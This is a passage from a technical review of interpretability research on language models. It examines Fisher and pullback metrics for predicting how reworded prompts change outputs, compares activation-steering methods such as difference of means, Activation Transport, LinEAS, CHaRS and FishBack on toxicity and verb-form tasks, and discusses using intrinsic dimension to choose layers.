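| Straight-line distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher length, metric from one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
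| Fisher length, average over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher length along the straight segment | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Same segment, Euclidean metric on probabilities | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Straight-line distance was unlikely to do well in this test. The replacement tokens were all near neighbours of the originals, so most edits were about equally long, and distances within a family typically varied by only 15% to 19% of their average. The outputs varied far more, and a distance that ignores the model can't be used to predict which edits the model will amplify.

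The last row uses a cruder metric on the output in place of the Fisher metric, and its result is only 0.03 to 0.05 worse. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the Jacobian and following it along the segment. The Fisher metric's weighting of tokens adds a small but consistent amount.

The integral in the table uses five steps. When Cavanagh and colleagues rechecked 40 families with ten steps, the correlation for Qwen rose from 0.83 to 0.87. They also found that the metric was larger in the middle of the segment than at its ends, by a factor of about 1.6 in Qwen and 4 in GPT-2. A point halfway between two token embeddings is not the embedding of any token, and the models seem unusually sensitive there.

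Replacing function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, changed the output most. The typical change in Qwen's output, measured by the square root of the symmetric KL divergence, was 0.40 for function words, 0.21 for changes of ending such as "work" to "works", and 0.34 for everything else. In GPT-2 the values were 0.27, 0.20 and 0.22. The segment lengths gave the same order in both models without using any information about grammar, whereas straight-line distance ranked function words as the least disruptive group in GPT-2.

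In Qwen, some of this reflects a change of language rather than grammar. Its vocabulary is multilingual, so the near neighbours of an English function word include its translations. In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous" produced a reply entirely in French and the largest change of any edit to that message. The next largest came from "vous", followed by a Spanish word for "can" and a German word for "my". The model had been instructed to answer in the customer's language, so these edits changed what it had to do. The two French edits ranked first and second out of 50 by segment length, but 32nd and 44th by straight-line distance. GPT-2's results suggest that function words would still come first in Qwen's averages if the translations were excluded, but by less.

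### How much of the agreement is built in

The metric comes from the second-order expansion of KL divergence, and the test checks how well the metric predicts KL divergence. For small enough edits, algebra guarantees a near-perfect correlation. Replacing a whole token is not a small edit, as the weak results from a single prompt show, so the test is still informative, but we need to be careful about what we take it to show.

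With enough steps, the length of the segment is the length of the curve that the model's prediction follows as one prompt blends into the other. The divergence between the endpoints depends only on where that curve begins and ends. A high correlation between the two therefore means that the curves are fairly direct, or at least that they are indirect to a similar degree. This is informative about the two models, since a network like the x² + y² example would not produce a high correlation, but it is a much weaker result than finding that geometry predicts behaviour.

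When Cavanagh and colleagues replaced the target with the straight-line change in the final activation, the metric derived from that change generally performed best. This result also suggests that the best metric is whichever one matches the target.

The segment length doesn't save any computation either. Computing it takes six passes through the model, including one on the edited prompt, and each pass also computes derivatives. A single ordinary pass on the edited prompt gives the exact answer. Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge this and present the segment length as evidence that the geometric picture is right.

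The metric at the original prompt saves computation only if it can rank edits that the model has never run. One could then compute G once and score thousands of replacements by matrix multiplication. Across pairs of an original message and one of its edits, this metric had a correlation of 0.35 in GPT-2, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distance. Of the five edits it rated most disruptive, an average of 1.4 were among the actual top five, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. In Qwen the correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.21 for straight-line distance, so the derivatives added essentially nothing. The metric at the edited prompt reached 0.61, but computing it requires running the edit.

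Even the GPT-2 result needs to be compared with a stronger baseline, such as a rule that flags function words. That rule requires no derivatives, and the metric at the original prompt ranked function words too low in both models. The models are also small, with 0.6 billion and 124 million parameters, and the target covers only the first token of the reply. For now, the pullback metric describes well how these models respond to a reworded prompt, but it is unreliable for predicting that response with little computation.

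### When the sensitive directions depend on the architecture

The output is most sensitive to small changes in the directions where G is largest. A study of the visual cortex gives a reason to be cautious about interpreting these directions. Azeglio and colleagues trained networks to predict the responses of neurons in macaque monkeys looking at photographs, using 50 neurons from V1, an early visual area, and 50 from V4, a later one. They then computed the Fisher metric on images and examined the changes to an image that it stretched most.

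If these directions reflected the brain, they should be similar in two networks fitted to the same brain area. The test used Inception and ResNet, two standard image architectures that predicted the neurons about equally well. The directions differed more between the two architectures fitted to the same area than between fits of one architecture to the two areas, so they depended more on the network than on the neurons it was fitted to. They also looked like fine-grained noise.

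The likely cause is that photographs vary in only some of the directions in which an image can change. Training constrains the network's response in those directions but leaves its slopes in the others more or less to chance, and the Fisher metric counts all slopes equally. A much simpler model with 12 adjustable parameters at its front end gave cleaner directions, but its predictions correlated at only 0.20 with the V1 responses, compared with 0.75 for Inception.

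Azeglio and colleagues propose a different remedy. They add increasing amounts of random noise to the stimulus, compute the Fisher information at each noise level, and sum the results. The sum reflects which stimuli occur and how well the neurons distinguish distant ones. Its average size over stimuli also gives the exact mutual information between stimulus and response. With this version, networks fitted to the same area gave more similar results than networks of the same architecture fitted to different areas. The leading directions were edge-like for V1 and broader for V4. The method requires training a diffusion model, so it takes more computation than the ordinary metric.

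This problem doesn't carry over directly to language models. The cortex networks were stand-ins for something else, whereas a language model's G is an exact property of that model. If G shows that the model is highly sensitive to a strange direction, that sensitivity is real, and someone looking for adversarial inputs would want to know about it. The problem arises when an analyst treats the leading directions as evidence about language, or about what the model does with ordinary text. Comparing separately trained models would be a good check on such inferences.

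Weighting the directions by how much activations vary along them would also help. If Σ is the covariance of small, naturally occurring, zero-mean displacements, then ½ Tr(GΣ) is approximately the average KL divergence they cause. A direction along which activations don't vary on real text then adds nothing, even if the output is very sensitive to it.

### Measuring what a layer does to its inputs

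The same mathematics can also describe how changes in the input affect a hidden layer, rather than how the layer affects the output. Let J now be the Jacobian of the layers below, taken with respect to a few known properties of the input, such as the position and angle of an object in a picture. JᵀJ is then the layer's ordinary Euclidean metric pulled back to those properties. A large diagonal entry means that a small change in the corresponding property moves the activation a long way.

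Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, used this method to study how small networks turn continuous inputs into yes-or-no answers. Each input was two angles. The network had to decide which half of the circle each angle was in and combine the two results with a logical operation such as AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one result is true).

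After training, the hidden layer stretched the inputs near the boundaries between the half-circles and compressed them elsewhere. The output layer stretched them only where the final answer changed. In the AND task, for example, when the first angle was in the "false" half, the answer was false whatever the second angle was, so the hidden layer stretched the inputs near the second angle's boundary but the output layer did not. Brandon and colleagues conclude that these networks first sort the inputs into categories and then apply the logical operation.

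The two stages don't always occupy separate layers. A network with one hidden layer learned XOR about as well as one with two, but its hidden layer mixed the sorting with the logic. What a network learned also depended on the size of its starting weights. Networks with small starting weights learned to discard the irrelevant parts of the input and gave correct answers in a region that Brandon and colleagues had left out of training. Networks with large starting weights changed little from their random starting state and failed in that region. Researchers call these regimes rich and lazy learning, respectively.

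Some of the stretching comes from how the input is encoded. The network receives each angle as a cosine and a sine, and only the sign of the sine matters when the boundaries are at 0 and 180 degrees. A layer that keeps the sine and drops the cosine will automatically stretch the circle near those boundaries, because the sine changes fastest there. The network learns which of the two to drop. The paper's analysis of a purely linear network gives exactly this pattern. Brandon and colleagues call their work mostly descriptive, and it has yet to be extended from these toy networks to large ones.

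Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, turned the idea into a way of comparing networks, which they call metric similarity analysis. For each input, let G₁ and G₂ be the two networks' pullback matrices. Solving G₁v = λG₂v gives a set of values λ, which are the ratios between the networks' squared stretching in different directions. The distance at that input is

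d = 1 − √(λ_min / λ_max),

and the analysis averages it over all inputs. It is 0 when the networks stretch every direction in the same proportion, and it approaches 1 when one of them nearly flattens a direction that the other keeps.

In the earlier toy case where a layer deletes b from (10a, b), CKA stays at 0.99995, while this distance rises to its maximum of 1 as b shrinks to nothing. The distance is 0.9 when a layer shrinks the earlier square's second coordinate to a tenth, even though a later layer could easily undo that. It is only about 0.01 at the corners when a layer adds a tenth of the product as a third coordinate, so it is no better than CKA at detecting a small coordinate on which the answer depends.

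In the main experiment, networks learned to sort points on a square into classes under rich or lazy learning. The two kinds of network were nearly identical by Procrustes distance. By metric similarity analysis, they were much further apart than training runs of the same kind. Metric similarity analysis also distinguished two architectures trained to remember a pair of angles. With RSA, a trained network of one architecture was equally similar to trained and untrained networks of the other. A version of metric similarity analysis based on the Fisher metric worked on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, and its values changed steadily as the generator followed its text prompt more strictly.

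These are fair demonstrations, though the answer was already known for the rich and lazy networks. The formula ignores the overall amount of stretching at each input, so it cannot distinguish a network that stretches all directions near a class boundary from one that does not. With a single input property there is only one λ, so the distance between any two networks is zero.

The larger obstacle for language models is that the method needs a known set of continuous input properties. An analyst can create one, for instance by blending a few text embeddings, but then the result depends on the blend. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also leave open how this kind of geometry relates to a network's outputs, and the Fisher metric could help with that. In the rotating square, the Euclidean pullback gives both coordinates the same weight because rotation preserves distances, while the Fisher metric is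 zero for the coordinate that the final step ignores. Computing both at one layer would separate the properties that the layer represents from those that later layers use for the current prediction.

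## Steering models with transport maps and Fisher metrics

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. Several research groups now use transport maps or the Fisher metric to choose the edit. Steering is a harder test of the geometry than describing a model's computation, because the chosen edit can be compared with a much simpler one.

### The difference of means

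For the simple edit, an analyst averages one layer's activations over each of two sets of texts, say toxic and non-toxic comments. The steering vector is Δ = m(T) − m(S), where m(S) is the toxic mean and m(T) is the non-toxic mean. While the model generates text, the analyst replaces each activation h with h + αΔ. The number α sets the strength of the edit, and α = 1 moves every activation by the full difference of means.

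This edit is an optimal transport map when the two clouds are Gaussian and have the same covariance. The optimal map between Gaussian clouds shifts the mean and adjusts the spread, and with equal covariances only the shift remains. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, therefore describe the difference of means as optimal transport between clouds that differ only in position. A more elaborate method can improve on this edit only by using information beyond the two means.

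The clouds here come from different texts at the same layer, whereas earlier sections compared different layers on the same texts. Toxic comments have no natural non-toxic partners, so there is a better reason than before to use optimal transport to choose the coupling.

### Comparing methods at equal effect

Stronger steering usually removes more toxicity but also damages the text more. Comparing two methods at the same nominal strength can therefore favour whichever steers more strongly in practice. In an extreme case, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, added difference-of-means vectors at every layer of DeepSeek-7B. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.3% to 0.07%, but the model became unusable. Its perplexity on Wikipedia, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.5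 to more than 1,000.

Comparing the side effects of two steering methods fairly requires first adjusting their strengths until both have the same effect on the target. This adjustment can reverse which method looks better. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, compared an elaborate transport map with the difference of means in Granite-3.1-2B. At strength 3, text generated with the transport map had 17% higher perplexity, as scored by a separate model, but was also much less toxic. The difference of means needed a strength of about 4.4 to reduce toxicity to the same level, and at equal toxicity the transport map's text had 12.5% lower perplexity.

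### Transport one coordinate at a time

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, drop the assumption that the two clouds have the same spread. Their method, Activation Transport, handles each coordinate of an activation separately, because optimal transport on a line only requires sorting. For each coordinate, it works as follows:

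1. Average the coordinate over the tokens of each text, which gives one value per text.
2. Sort the source values and the target values, and pair them in order.
3. Fit the line ωx + β that minimises the squared error over these pairs.

If a(i) and b(i) are the sorted source and target values after subtracting their means m(a) and m(b), the solution is

ω = Σ a(i) b(i) / Σ a(i)², β = m(b) − ω m(a).

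Suppose the source values are 0, 1 and 2 and the target values are 1, 3 and 5. The means are 1 and 3, and the centred values are −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2. The slope ω is therefore 4/2 = 2 and β is 3 − 2 = 1. The map 2x + 1 carries the source values exactly onto the targets. Adding the difference of means would instead give 2, 3 and 4, which have the right average but too little spread. (The paper's printed formula has the target values' sum of squares in the denominator. That would give a slope of 0.5, which does not minimise the error.)

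The strength λ interpolates between the original value x and its destination T(x) = ωx + β, which gives (1 − λ)x + λT(x). At λ = 0.5 the three values become 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The transport is complete at λ = 1, so the theory gives a reason to choose that setting, whereas with an ordinary steering vector the analyst has to find a good strength by trial and error.

Activation Transport treats each coordinate separately, which makes it fast but discards any relation between coordinates. Suppose the source points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the target points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate takes the values −1 and 1 in both sets, so Activation Transport leaves every point where it is, even though no source point matches a target point. The difference of means is also zero.

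Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts from a collection known to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.56% in Gemma-2-2B (a factor of 7.5) and from 5.80% to 1.35% in Llama-3-8B (a factor of 4.3). A version that only shifts each coordinate by its difference of means reduced this share by factors of 7.7 and 4.2, so matching the spreads as well made no visible difference to toxicity.

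Steering helped slightly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemma's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 26.0% with the full map and to 25.1% with the shift alone. Llama's rose from 25.5% to 33.2% with the full map and to 32.9% with the shift alone.

The full map's clearest advantage was that it worked at its recommended strength, λ = 1. When the goal was to make Gemma write about a chosen concept, the full map was most effective at about that strength, while the shift alone needed about 2.5 and a vector derived from a linear classifier needed about 5 for a similar result. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, the full map at λ = 1 raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to 95%. The full map saves the analyst from searching for the right strength, but such a search would bring the simpler methods close to the same result on most of these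 tasks.

### Fitting all the layers together

Activation Transport fits its maps one layer at a time, rerunning the model after each fit to account for earlier maps when fitting later ones. It still fits the early maps without accounting for their effects on later layers. LinEAS, which Rodríguez and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the maps for all layers together by gradient descent. It minimises the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the steered source activations and the ordinary target activations, summed over every coordinate and layer.

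The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations when each method had only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences to learn from.

| Model | No steering | Activation Transport | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.00 | 1.60 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 | 2.23 | 2.30 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92 | 2.25 | 1.88 |

LinEAS did better than Activation Transport in three models and about equally well in DeepSeek-7B, but these comparisons did not match the strength of the two interventions. In Gemma, LinEAS raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 14.8 to 15.5, while Activation Transport left it at 14.8, so part of LinEAS's advantage may come from intervening more strongly.

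Training the layers together also allows a penalty on the number of coordinates that the maps change. In Qwen-7B, editing about 1% of the coordinates reduced toxicity as much as editing all of them, and perplexity and exam accuracy improved. The maps were also easier to combine. When separately trained maps for two concepts, such as "night" and "elephant", were combined, both concepts appeared in the same text 19% of the time with LinEAS and 1.3% with Activation Transport. Asking for both in the prompt worked 17% of the time.

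Both methods use one-dimensional transport, so these results are better evidence for joint training than for transport. One could test how much transport contributes by training the same maps jointly with a loss that matches only the means.

### Giving different activations different pushes

Toxic comments include insults, threats and obscenities, and the best push for one may not be the best for another. CHaRS, the method that Abdullaev and colleagues propose, assumes that the activations expressing a concept form several clusters, and moves each cluster in its own direction:

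1. Sort the source activations into k clusters, and do the same for the target activations.
2. Find an entropy-smoothed coupling π between the two sets of cluster centres.
3. For each source cluster i, compute the displacement D(i) from its centre to the average of the target centres that π pairs with it, weighted by mass.
4. Move each new activation by a weighted average of these displacements, giving more weight to clusters that are large or nearby.

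With a single cluster, this is the difference of means. Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests), toxicity and image style. They report better control than with standard steering and, on Gemma-2-2B, 21% less toxicity than with Activation Transport.

Makarov proved that the choice of coupling matters less than this description suggests. Let p(i) be the share of source points in cluster i and μ(i) its centre, and let q(j) and ν(j) be the same quantities for target cluster j. Averaging the displacements with the cluster sizes as weights gives

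Σ p(i) D(i) = Σ π(i, j) ν(j) − Σ p(i) μ(i) = Σ q(j) ν(j) − m(S) = m(T) − m(S) = Δ.

The second step only requires each target cluster to receive its share of the mass, which every coupling ensures. The average displacement therefore equals the difference of means even when the coupling is not optimal.

For example, suppose three quarters of the source points are at 0 and the rest at 4, while three quarters of the target points are at 2 and the rest at 10. The difference of means is 4 − 1 = 3. The optimal plan sends 0 to 2 and 4 to 10, so the displacements are 2 and 6, and their weighted average is 3. A plan that ignores distance sends both clusters to the overall target mean of 4, so the displacements are 4 and 0, but their weighted average is still 3.

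If w(i) is the weight that an activation x gives to cluster i, the push it receives is

d(x) = Δ + Σ (w(i) − p(i)) D(i).

The coupling can affect the push only if the weights differ from the cluster sizes. In the released CHaRS code for toxicity, a token's weights typically differed from the cluster sizes by only about 2%, and the average push was within 3% of the difference of means. The weights differ so little because the code forms four clusters from averages of whole texts, and the centres of these clusters lie close together and far from any individual token.

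To find out whether this small difference mattered, Makarov ran the released code on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B and compared it with the shift-only version of Activation Transport, which adds a difference of means at every layer. Makarov tested each model at two strengths and measured toxicity and perplexity. The two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight comparisons, within margins set beforehand at 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. When applied at a single layer with a strength of 2, CHaRS and the difference of means produced identical continuations for about half of the prompts.

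These tests cover only toxicity in two small models, while CHaRS's most extensive results are on jailbreaking. The default settings also did better than the difference of means on Granite when Makarov fitted both on each text's last token instead of the average over its tokens.

### A sharper map and an awkward control

The proof also shows how to build a map that can differ from the difference of means. Makarov's sharper variant forms 32 clusters from individual tokens, uses a coupling with very little smoothing, and favours nearby clusters much more strongly. Among the nearer half of the clusters, one can get at most 2.7 times the distance-based weight of another at the default setting, and at most about 22,000 times in the sharper variant.

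At strength 3, this variant left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the difference of means did on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite, depending on the random start of the clustering. In one run on Granite, out of 3,000 continuations, the number that a classifier rated as probably toxic fell from 128 to 30. The advantage remained when Makarov compressed the models' weights to eight or four bits.

The evidence is stronger for Granite than for Gemma. The main classifier was trained on the same collection of comments as the steering maps, so the maps might have removed exactly what that classifier detects. Two classifiers trained on other data also showed the advantage on Granite, but only one of them did on Gemma. The advantage also appears at strengths where steering already raises perplexity substantially. At strength 3, the difference of means had raised it by about a third in both models.

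Makarov also tested a control map, built from the same clusters and coupling but giving every cluster nearly the same weight, regardless of its size or distance. This map pushes all tokens in almost the same direction, so it is close to a single steering vector. It still left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means on both models. On Gemma, the sharper variant left 39% less, so most of its gain may come from a better single vector. On Granite, the control left 29% less and the sharper variant 61% less, so treating tokens differently may help more there.

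The coupling does matter once the map strongly favours nearby clusters. With the heavier smoothing of the CHaRS code, the sharper variant reduced the text to repeated fragments at strength 3. This result only compares a sharp coupling with a blurred one. Makarov did not try sending each toxic cluster to the nearest non-toxic one, or computing a separate difference of means within each cluster of tokens. Without those comparisons, we don't know whether optimal transport is necessary or whether any sensible pairing would work as well.

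Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, steer activations with a Schrödinger bridge, a version of optimal transport in which the moving points also diffuse at random. They apply it on a sphere, so the edit changes an activation's direction but not its length. To avoid steering where it isn't needed, they weaken or cancel the edit when a prompt's activation doesn't resemble the examples used for fitting. They report better results than earlier methods in nearly all combinations of four models and several tasks, with little damage to unrelated abilities. Because this check can be added to other steering methods, a fair test of the transport component would compare it with difference-of-means steering that uses the same check.

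### Dual coordinates at the output layer

Transport maps move activations towards those of the target texts, without using any information about what later layers do with them. The Fisher metric supplies that information. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, study the simplest case, the final activation h just before the unembedding matrix. They describe each activation in a second way, by its dual coordinates

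φ(h) = Σ p(i) u(i),

where u(i) is the unembedding row for token i and p(i) is its probability. This is the average row under the model's current prediction.

The midpoint between two contexts differs depending on whether it is taken between their activations or their dual coordinates. Suppose one context gives "Paris", "Berlin" and "the" probabilities of 0.81, 0.01 and 0.18, and another gives them 0.01, 0.81 and 0.18. Halfway between the activations, each token's score is the average of its original scores, and the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. "The" is now the most likely token, though neither context favoured it. Halfway between the dual coordinates, the probabilities are the plain averages, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, assuming that the activations can produce any three probabilities.

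Ordinary steering can raise unrelated tokens in the same way. If β is the direction of a probe for some concept, ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to h. Park and colleagues instead look for the activation h′ that has the desired concept score, βᵀh′ = c, and whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original. The derivative of this divergence with respect to h′ is φ(h′) − φ(h). At a minimum under the constraint, the derivative must be a multiple of β, so

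φ(h′) = φ(h) + tβ.

The best edit is therefore a straight line in the dual coordinates. A small step δ changes φ by Hδ, where H is the Fisher matrix at the output, so we can follow the path by repeatedly solving Hδ = εβ for δ. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to H because it has many near-zero eigenvalues when the model's prediction is confident.

They also prove that this edit minimises changes to everything except the target concept, under two assumptions. The first, which they describe as stringent, is that the probe's score fully determines the probability of the concept. The second is that the concept is separable from the rest of the prediction. When steering from male to female words, for example, this requires the ratio of the probabilities of "father" and "mother" to always equal the ratio for "uncle" and "aunt".

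In one example, Gemma-3-4B was completing a sentence about costs to US taxpayers that ended in "to build and", and the goal was to change its prediction from "maintain" to "maintains". Ordinary steering gave a lot of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability almost directly from one verb form to the other. Dual steering also disturbed other predictions less across a range of concepts, both in Gemma and in MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text.

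The exception is important because it involves the usual steering vector, a difference of mean activations. When β was this vector, ordinary steering also caused little off-target KL divergence for several concepts, although it could still change the ranking of the other tokens. The case against ordinary steering is therefore strongest when the vector comes from another kind of probe.

### FishBack's direction

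Most steering takes place at intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues leave to future work. Wang and colleagues' method, FishBack, uses the pullback metric G from the previous section. A small step δ causes a KL divergence of about ½δᵀGδ.

If J is the Jacobian of the later layers, a step δ changes the final activation by Jδ and the concept score by βᵀJδ. This can be written as qᵀδ, with q = Jᵀβ. The problem is to minimise ½δᵀGδ while changing the score by a chosen amount ρ, so that qᵀδ = ρ. At the minimum, Gδ must be a multiple of q, so δ is a multiple of G⁻¹q. The constraint fixes its length:

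δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q), with a cost of ρ² / (2 qᵀG⁻¹q).

If G were the identity, this would be a step along q itself, which we can call the Euclidean step.

Take G = diag(4, 0.25), q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1, and let the penalty for a step δ be ½δᵀGδ. Both coordinates raise the concept score equally, but a step along the first has 16 times the penalty of an equally long step along the second. The Euclidean step is (0.5, 0.5), and its penalty is ½(4 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25), or about 0.53. The best step is about (0.06, 0.94), and its penalty is about 0.12. The Euclidean step has about 4.5 times the penalty of the best step for the same change in the concept score.

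If q were (1, 0), the two steps would be identical. The metric can help only if the concept direction combines directions where the Fisher metric is large with directions where it is small.

The metric G is uneven in real models. In GPT-2 small, its largest eigenvalue was at least 49 million times its smallest in a typical case at every layer tested. The difference between G and the closest multiple of the identity was at least 97% as large as G. In two models with eight billion parameters, G had the equivalent of about three to six important directions out of 4,096, although this estimate covers only the 50 leading directions.

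If the largest eigenvalue is κ times the smallest, the largest possible saving is a factor of (κ + 1)²/(4κ). This is 4.5 for the ratio of 16 in the example, and more than ten million for GPT-2 small. The measured savings were far smaller.

### What FishBack achieved

Wang and colleagues tested three concepts, each a change of verb form: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They chose contexts where the model was already about to produce a verb, and steered until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the combined probability of the old and new forms. They then removed the verb forms from the vocabulary, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and measured their KL divergence from the original prediction.

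The table gives the median ratio of other methods' off-target change to FishBack's at the same level of the target. Values above 1 favour FishBack. The columns for the larger models cover only early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Vector from one pair of prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Classifier direction | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
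| Euclidean version of FishBack | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

Compared with individual existing methods, FishBack reduced off-target change by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 small and 1.8 to 3.6 on the larger models. The factor of 6.5 is from a comparison with a weak method. The difference-of-means method performed much closer to FishBack, and it caused less off-target change than FishBack in about three out of ten cases on GPT-2 small.

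The Euclidean version is the most informative comparison because it differs from FishBack only in omitting the metric's correction to the direction. On GPT-2 small, where the calculation of G is exact, the metric accounts for a factor of only 1.3. The larger factor for Qwen is less reliable because it comes from a minority of cases. The Euclidean version reached only 23% to 36% of its targets in that model, compared with 68% to 75% for FishBack.

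One reason for the modest gain may be that FishBack does not take the step given by the theory. Wang and colleagues modified that step because it can make very little progress towards the concept in real layers. They fix the share of the step that points along q, and use the metric only to choose the rest. The modified step is not guaranteed to beat the Euclidean step. With the setting for GPT-2 small, its cost in the example above would be about 2.9, more than five times that of the Euclidean step.

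Another reason is that crude directions can be nearly as good as the best one. Adding movement along a direction of zero Fisher length leaves the estimated disturbance unchanged, and most directions in these layers have Fisher length close to zero. A difference of means can therefore point far from the optimal direction and still cause little extra disturbance.

In the larger models, the advantage disappeared at the deepest layers tested, about three quarters of the way through. FishBack had no significant gain over its Euclidean version there, and only three of 36 tests comparing it with all the methods were significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the metric being more even at those layers. That is plausible for Qwen, but in Llama the metric was almost exactly as uneven at layer 24, where one of 18 tests was significant, as at layer 16, where 10 were. In GPT-2 small, the layer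 with the most uneven metric, layer 3, had the smallest share of significant results.

Their theory also predicts larger gains when the concept direction is spread across directions with large and small weights in the metric. At the deepest layers of the larger models, this spread predicted the gain in individual cases fairly well (correlations of 0.50 and 0.62). At the early layers, the correlation was near zero, although the average gain was larger.

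FishBack also takes a lot of computation. On the larger models, steering a single next-token prediction takes the equivalent of about 340 partial passes through the network, while a difference of means takes one addition. All three concepts are verb endings, whose old and new tokens come in pairs. A concept such as honesty has no such list of pairs, so both the target and the off-target change would be harder to define.

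### Following a fitted curve

Another approach keeps the edited activation close to those the model produces naturally. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages.

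They also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities, then checked whether distances between answers matched in the two spaces. The table gives the correlations with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

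To test whether the curve affected behaviour, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with points on a path between two answers. Along the fitted curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some tasks unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the possible answers. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural order, and found paths that bent like the fitted curve.

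From this they conclude that the geometry of activations causally shapes behaviour, and that steering requires finding the right geometry and not just the right direction. The experiment shows that activations on the curve produce normal outputs and that activations away from it often don't. But a model could produce much of this pattern without using the curve in its computation. Suppose the later layers score each month linearly, by how far the activation points in that month's direction. The straight path from January to July then passes through the centre of the loop, where every month has the same score, while the path around the loop keeps the model's predictions confident.

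The straight line and the curve also have the same endpoints, so both produce the same output if the goal is to change the answer from Monday to Thursday. The curve is useful only for reaching intermediate answers, and only when the possible answers have a known order or layout.

FishBack selects each step only by its effect on the next-token probabilities, so it can move an activation to a point that no text would produce, with unknown effects on later tokens. A fitted curve keeps the activation close to those that text does produce, but it doesn't measure how much each step changes unrelated predictions.

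### Does better control explain the model?

Knowing only that an edit controls a network's output is not enough to tell which rule the network uses. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when a corner of the rotating square has a positive first coordinate. Adding (4, 0) to every corner makes it always output "yes". The same edit works on a network that outputs "yes" when the *sum* of the coordinates is positive, although before the edit the two networks give different outputs for corner D at (1, −1), where the sum is zero.

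The same is true of the transport maps. Researchers fit them to the positions of toxic and non-toxic activations, without using any information about how the model produces either kind of text. Success can easily mislead here, as Makarov's near-constant control shows. A map based on a theory of distinct clusters still beat the baseline by a wide margin after Makarov had removed nearly all of its ability to treat the clusters differently.

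FishBack has a better claim to explain something about the model, because comparing it with its Euclidean version isolates the effect of the metric. The improvement over that version is small but consistent, which is evidence that the Fisher metric captures some of the side effects of an edit. FishBack does not explain how GPT-2 chooses between "run" and "runs", because the concept direction comes from a probe and the calculation would be the same for any other concept.

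A stronger test of the metric as an explanation would be to use it to predict which unrelated tokens an edit will disturb, before running the edited model. A simple baseline is to assume that the edit will most affect tokens whose unembedding rows point in nearly the same direction as the steering vector.

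## Using layer geometry to choose layers, prune them and detect errors

Researchers also use layer geometry without editing activations, to decide which layer to take features from, which layers to delete, where to focus interpretability work, and whether to trust an answer. Each use has a simple alternative, such as picking a fixed depth or random layers.

### Choosing a layer without labels

People often use features from a trained network for another task, and the last layer is frequently a poor source of them. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to find a better layer without labels. It relies on the intrinsic dimension of a layer cloud, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it. A wire coiled through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along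 the wire locates any point on it.

To estimate the dimension d, they find each activation's nearest and second-nearest neighbours, at distances r₁ and r₂, and compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points are about equally dense within each small neighbourhood, then

P(μ > x) = x^(−d), which gives the estimate d = N / Σ log μ(i) for N points.

In one dimension, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest neighbour half of the time. In ten dimensions, this happens about once in 1,000 cases. If μ is the ratio of the second distance to the first and log μ averages 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20.

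In ESM-2, a family of transformers trained on protein sequences, the dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half the layers, and rose again at the end. Valeriani and colleagues recommend the layers where the dimension is lowest after the first peak.

They tested this on proteins that share an ancestor but have very different sequences. In the low-dimensional layers, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were such relatives, compared with 40% in the last layer. Using these layers improved an existing search method by about 6%.

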